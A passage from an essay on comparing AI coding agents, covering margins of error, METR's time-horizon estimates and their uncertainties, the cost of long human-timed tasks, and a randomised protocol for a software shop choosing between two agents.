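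$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{u - \Delta^2}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 - 0.08^2}{50}} \approx 0.12$$

Using the same tasks cuts the margin from 19 points to 12, which is still more than the 8-point difference. If the agents were equally good, ten such tasks would split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. To bring the margin down to 8 points, the evaluator would need about 120 shared tasks, or about 290 separate tasks for each agent.

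Testing two agents on the same tasks narrows the margin of error in comparing them more when they tend to fail on the same ones. If their failures were unrelated, it would not narrow the margin at all. In practice, models tend to succeed on the same tasks, and METR says this makes its error bars for comparisons between models "a bit smaller".

Including similar tasks makes a comparison less precise than the number of tasks suggests. If the 50 tasks were 25 pairs of near-duplicates, with the same result on both tasks in each pair, they would provide no more information than 25 tasks. The margin of error for separate selections of tasks would rise from 19 points to 27. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of related tasks, and its method gives large families less weight, as Nguyen and Fithian describe.

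Long tasks are especially scarce. METR's January update raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If two agents are each tested on a separately selected set of 31 tasks and both succeed on about 60%, the margin of error on the difference between their success rates is 24 percentage points.

Adding tasks is expensive because someone must measure how long each one takes a person. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, since METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. He doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers willing to spend weeks on such a task, because they might have to leave their jobs.

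*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would cost upwards of a million dollars. At METR's minimum rate, those 3,200 hours of work would cost $160,000. The million-dollar estimate comes to more than $300 an hour, so it assumes much more expensive specialists or substantial other costs. Even $160,000 would strain many evaluators' budgets, and it doesn't include writing the tasks or running the agents.

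Measuring high reliability requires still more tasks. METR estimates that finding the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 very different tasks of each length. An agent that fails 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of completing all 300, so a perfect result on fewer tasks would be weak evidence that an agent is more reliable than that. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks can be faulty, or a perfect agent might appear to miss the target.

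### Human times for the longest tasks

Time horizons, which express an agent's ability as the length of task it can complete, are hard to estimate when models solve most of the tasks in the test, because METR needs tasks that a model usually fails to place an upper limit on its horizon. In April 2026, the hardest tasks in METR's collection took people about 30 hours, according to Lee, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of them.

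*The scariest chart in AI* (Natural 20) reports that METR's first estimate for that model was 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval that reached 98 hours. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method. Two days later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advises against taking the 12 hours literally.

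The upper end of this interval is more than 12 times the lower end. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the original estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so they don't show which of two models scoring above 16 hours is more capable.

The human times are also uncertain. METR typically has about four human attempts per task. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Cotra notes that such estimates are more common among the long tasks, which matter most for the latest models.

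ErnestScribbler calculated that allowing for uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals 14% wider. But if METR's participants were all slower or all faster than typical professionals by as much as people usually differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be about 5 hours or about 28. METR may also have used stronger programmers for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

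These errors hardly affect a comparison of two agents on the same tasks. If a task labelled 20 hours really takes 10, the label is wrong for both agents, and correcting it wouldn't change which tasks each one completed. The errors matter more when someone converts a horizon into hours of work saved or compares it with a horizon measured on other tasks.

### METR's November 2026 update

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added longer, more open-ended tasks to METR's collection and concluded that models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

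According to Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* report, some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. For example, they were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Models also improved on open-ended work. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the fact that METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, unless the bar was lower than usefulness or the two results come from different tasks. Either way, such ratings cannot show whether a model has become twice as good, which a time horizon is meant to show. METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to check.

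OpenAI has similarly reported that its models do worse on real tasks that its employees assign than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original collection. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

The direction of the gap is credible because it agrees with OpenAI's own account, but its size is much less certain. Naam converted the models' scores on Epoch's general index into time horizons, rather than using METR's measurements of these models, and compared the results with company figures for different tasks. METR also warns that its 80% horizons partly reflect the curve it fits, which has too few parameters to match the high and low ends separately.

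Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI could soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. In defending its chart, METR claims less for it than many of its users do. METR considers the long-run trend its most important result, not the time horizon of any particular model, and sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A buyer choosing between two leading agents needs to know about differences that small, so the chart is the wrong tool for that choice.

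To make published results more informative, Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting each model's chance of success against the time a task takes a person. Two agents might both have a horizon of eight hours, while one succeeds on 95% of one-hour tasks and the other on 75%. A company with mostly short tasks would see from the plot which one to try first.

### Different amounts of human help

Longer tasks also give people more chances to help. A new employee on a three-month project would ask questions, get feedback and hear about changes of plan. METR asks whether a hypothetical model with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets the usual feedback from a manager, or whether it could do the whole job alone. METR's tasks cannot answer this question because none involves a continuing exchange with a person.

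Published results may therefore reflect different amounts of human help. Suppose one supplier reports that its agent completes 80% of long repairs, and another reports 70%. If the first supplier's engineers answered questions for 30 minutes during each repair and the second agent worked alone, the ten extra successes in every 100 attempts took 50 hours of human time, or five hours each. That may be worthwhile for a repair that would take a developer a week, but not for one that would take an afternoon.

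People help the agent before the task begins by writing its instructions, connecting its tools and adjusting the harness until it works well. If the shop spent 40 hours on this setup and the agent then delivered 60 accepted fixes, the setup would add 40 minutes of human time to each fix. Over 2,400 fixes, it would add only one minute to each. A test in which one agent had a week of preparation and the other ran with its default settings compares the preparation as well as the agents.

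METR says that to calculate how much a given time horizon speeds up work, researchers would have to measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking results and writing code themselves. It suggests using detailed logs or screen recordings. An organisation that compares agents can collect the same information on a smaller scale.

### A protocol for the shop

The hypothetical shop has to choose between System A, which never asks questions, and System B, which asks about unclear reports before it starts. A fair comparison could test both systems on old defects first, then on new ones.

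1. The shop picks 50 defects at random from those its developers repaired in the past year. It restores the code as it was before each repair and removes the later history, so that neither agent can copy the original fix.
2. It sets the gates in advance. Hidden tests must fail on the broken code and pass on the developers' repair. Reviewers then use written criteria, without knowing which agent wrote a fix.
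3. Each run gets at most $5 and one hour. The shop is buying complete systems, so each agent keeps its own harness, and the shop records every version and setting.
4. A coin toss decides which agent goes first on each defect, and both run on the same day. Another toss decides which of two reviewers gets A's fix, while the other gets B's. Nobody reviews two fixes for one defect, because the second would go faster.
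5. Each agent attempts every defect three times. The shop chooses one of the three attempts at random beforehand and sends it to a reviewer if it passes the tests.
6. On 20 of the defects, each agent also makes one attempt with a reworded report and one with a code search tool that doesn't work.
7. People log the minutes they spend on setup, on B's questions and on review.
8. For the next three months, the shop assigns each new defect to A or B at random. A person still approves every merge. The shop records the time from report to merge and follows each accepted fix for 60 days.

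The last step is necessary because fixes for old defects never reach customers, so any faults that would show up later in those fixes stay hidden. Old defects are still useful because both agents can attempt the same ones. If both agents fixed the same new defect, the shop could merge only one of the fixes.

To produce a single overall score, the shop would have to decide how many minutes of review count the same as one later fault, and readers would not see that decision in the score. Reporting the measures separately avoids that decision, and the shop can show how much evidence supports each figure. If the shop gets 100 new defects in three months and accepts about 40 fixes from each agent, its report would draw on the following evidence.

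| Measure | Evidence for each agent |
|---|---|
| Pass rate on the hidden tests | 150 attempts at 50 old defects |
| Share of defects fixed in all three attempts | 50 old defects |
| Acceptance rate at the first review | One attempt at each of 50 old defects |
| Human minutes per accepted fix, with setup listed separately | Logs from old and new defects |
| Change in pass rate with a reworded report or a broken search tool | 20 old defects for each change |
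| Model fees per accepted fix | Bills for old and new defects |
| Cycle time | About 50 new defects |
| Faults found within 60 days | About 40 accepted fixes |

The test on old defects takes 300 ordinary runs and 80 with changed conditions. At $2 a run, model fees come to $760. If each defect takes an hour to prepare, each review takes 20 minutes and answering B's questions takes eight minutes per run, people will spend up to 109 hours on the test. At $1 a minute, that is about $6,500. Five more minutes of record-keeping for each new defect would add roughly $500. The whole comparison would cost about $7,800, not counting setup or the ordinary work of reviewing new fixes.

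This comparison may cost too much for a small shop. In the earlier example with 20-minute reviews, B saved $6.50 per accepted fix, so the shop would recover the cost only after about 1,200 fixes. A shop with fewer defects could skip the old ones and randomly assign only new defects, which costs far less, but it would have to accept a margin of error of about 19 points on a success rate near 60%.

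Even the full protocol leaves important questions open. If 10% of A's accepted fixes and 5% of B's later caused faults, the margin of error on that 5-point difference would be about 11 points, so the shop could not tell whether B was safer. It would be even less able to rule out a rare disaster, such as a fix that deletes customers' orders. The agents also share the same reviewers, so a backlog of A's fixes would lengthen B's cycle time too. And defects that take hours to repair are a poor guide to how either agent would handle a project of several months.

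The results also become outdated quickly. Collecting new defects for three months and following up for 60 days takes five months, but OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in less than three. The shop should therefore keep the 50 prepared defects to test new versions. For an agent that asks no questions, repeating the three ordinary attempts and the reviews would cost about $1,300, because the tests and criteria already exist.
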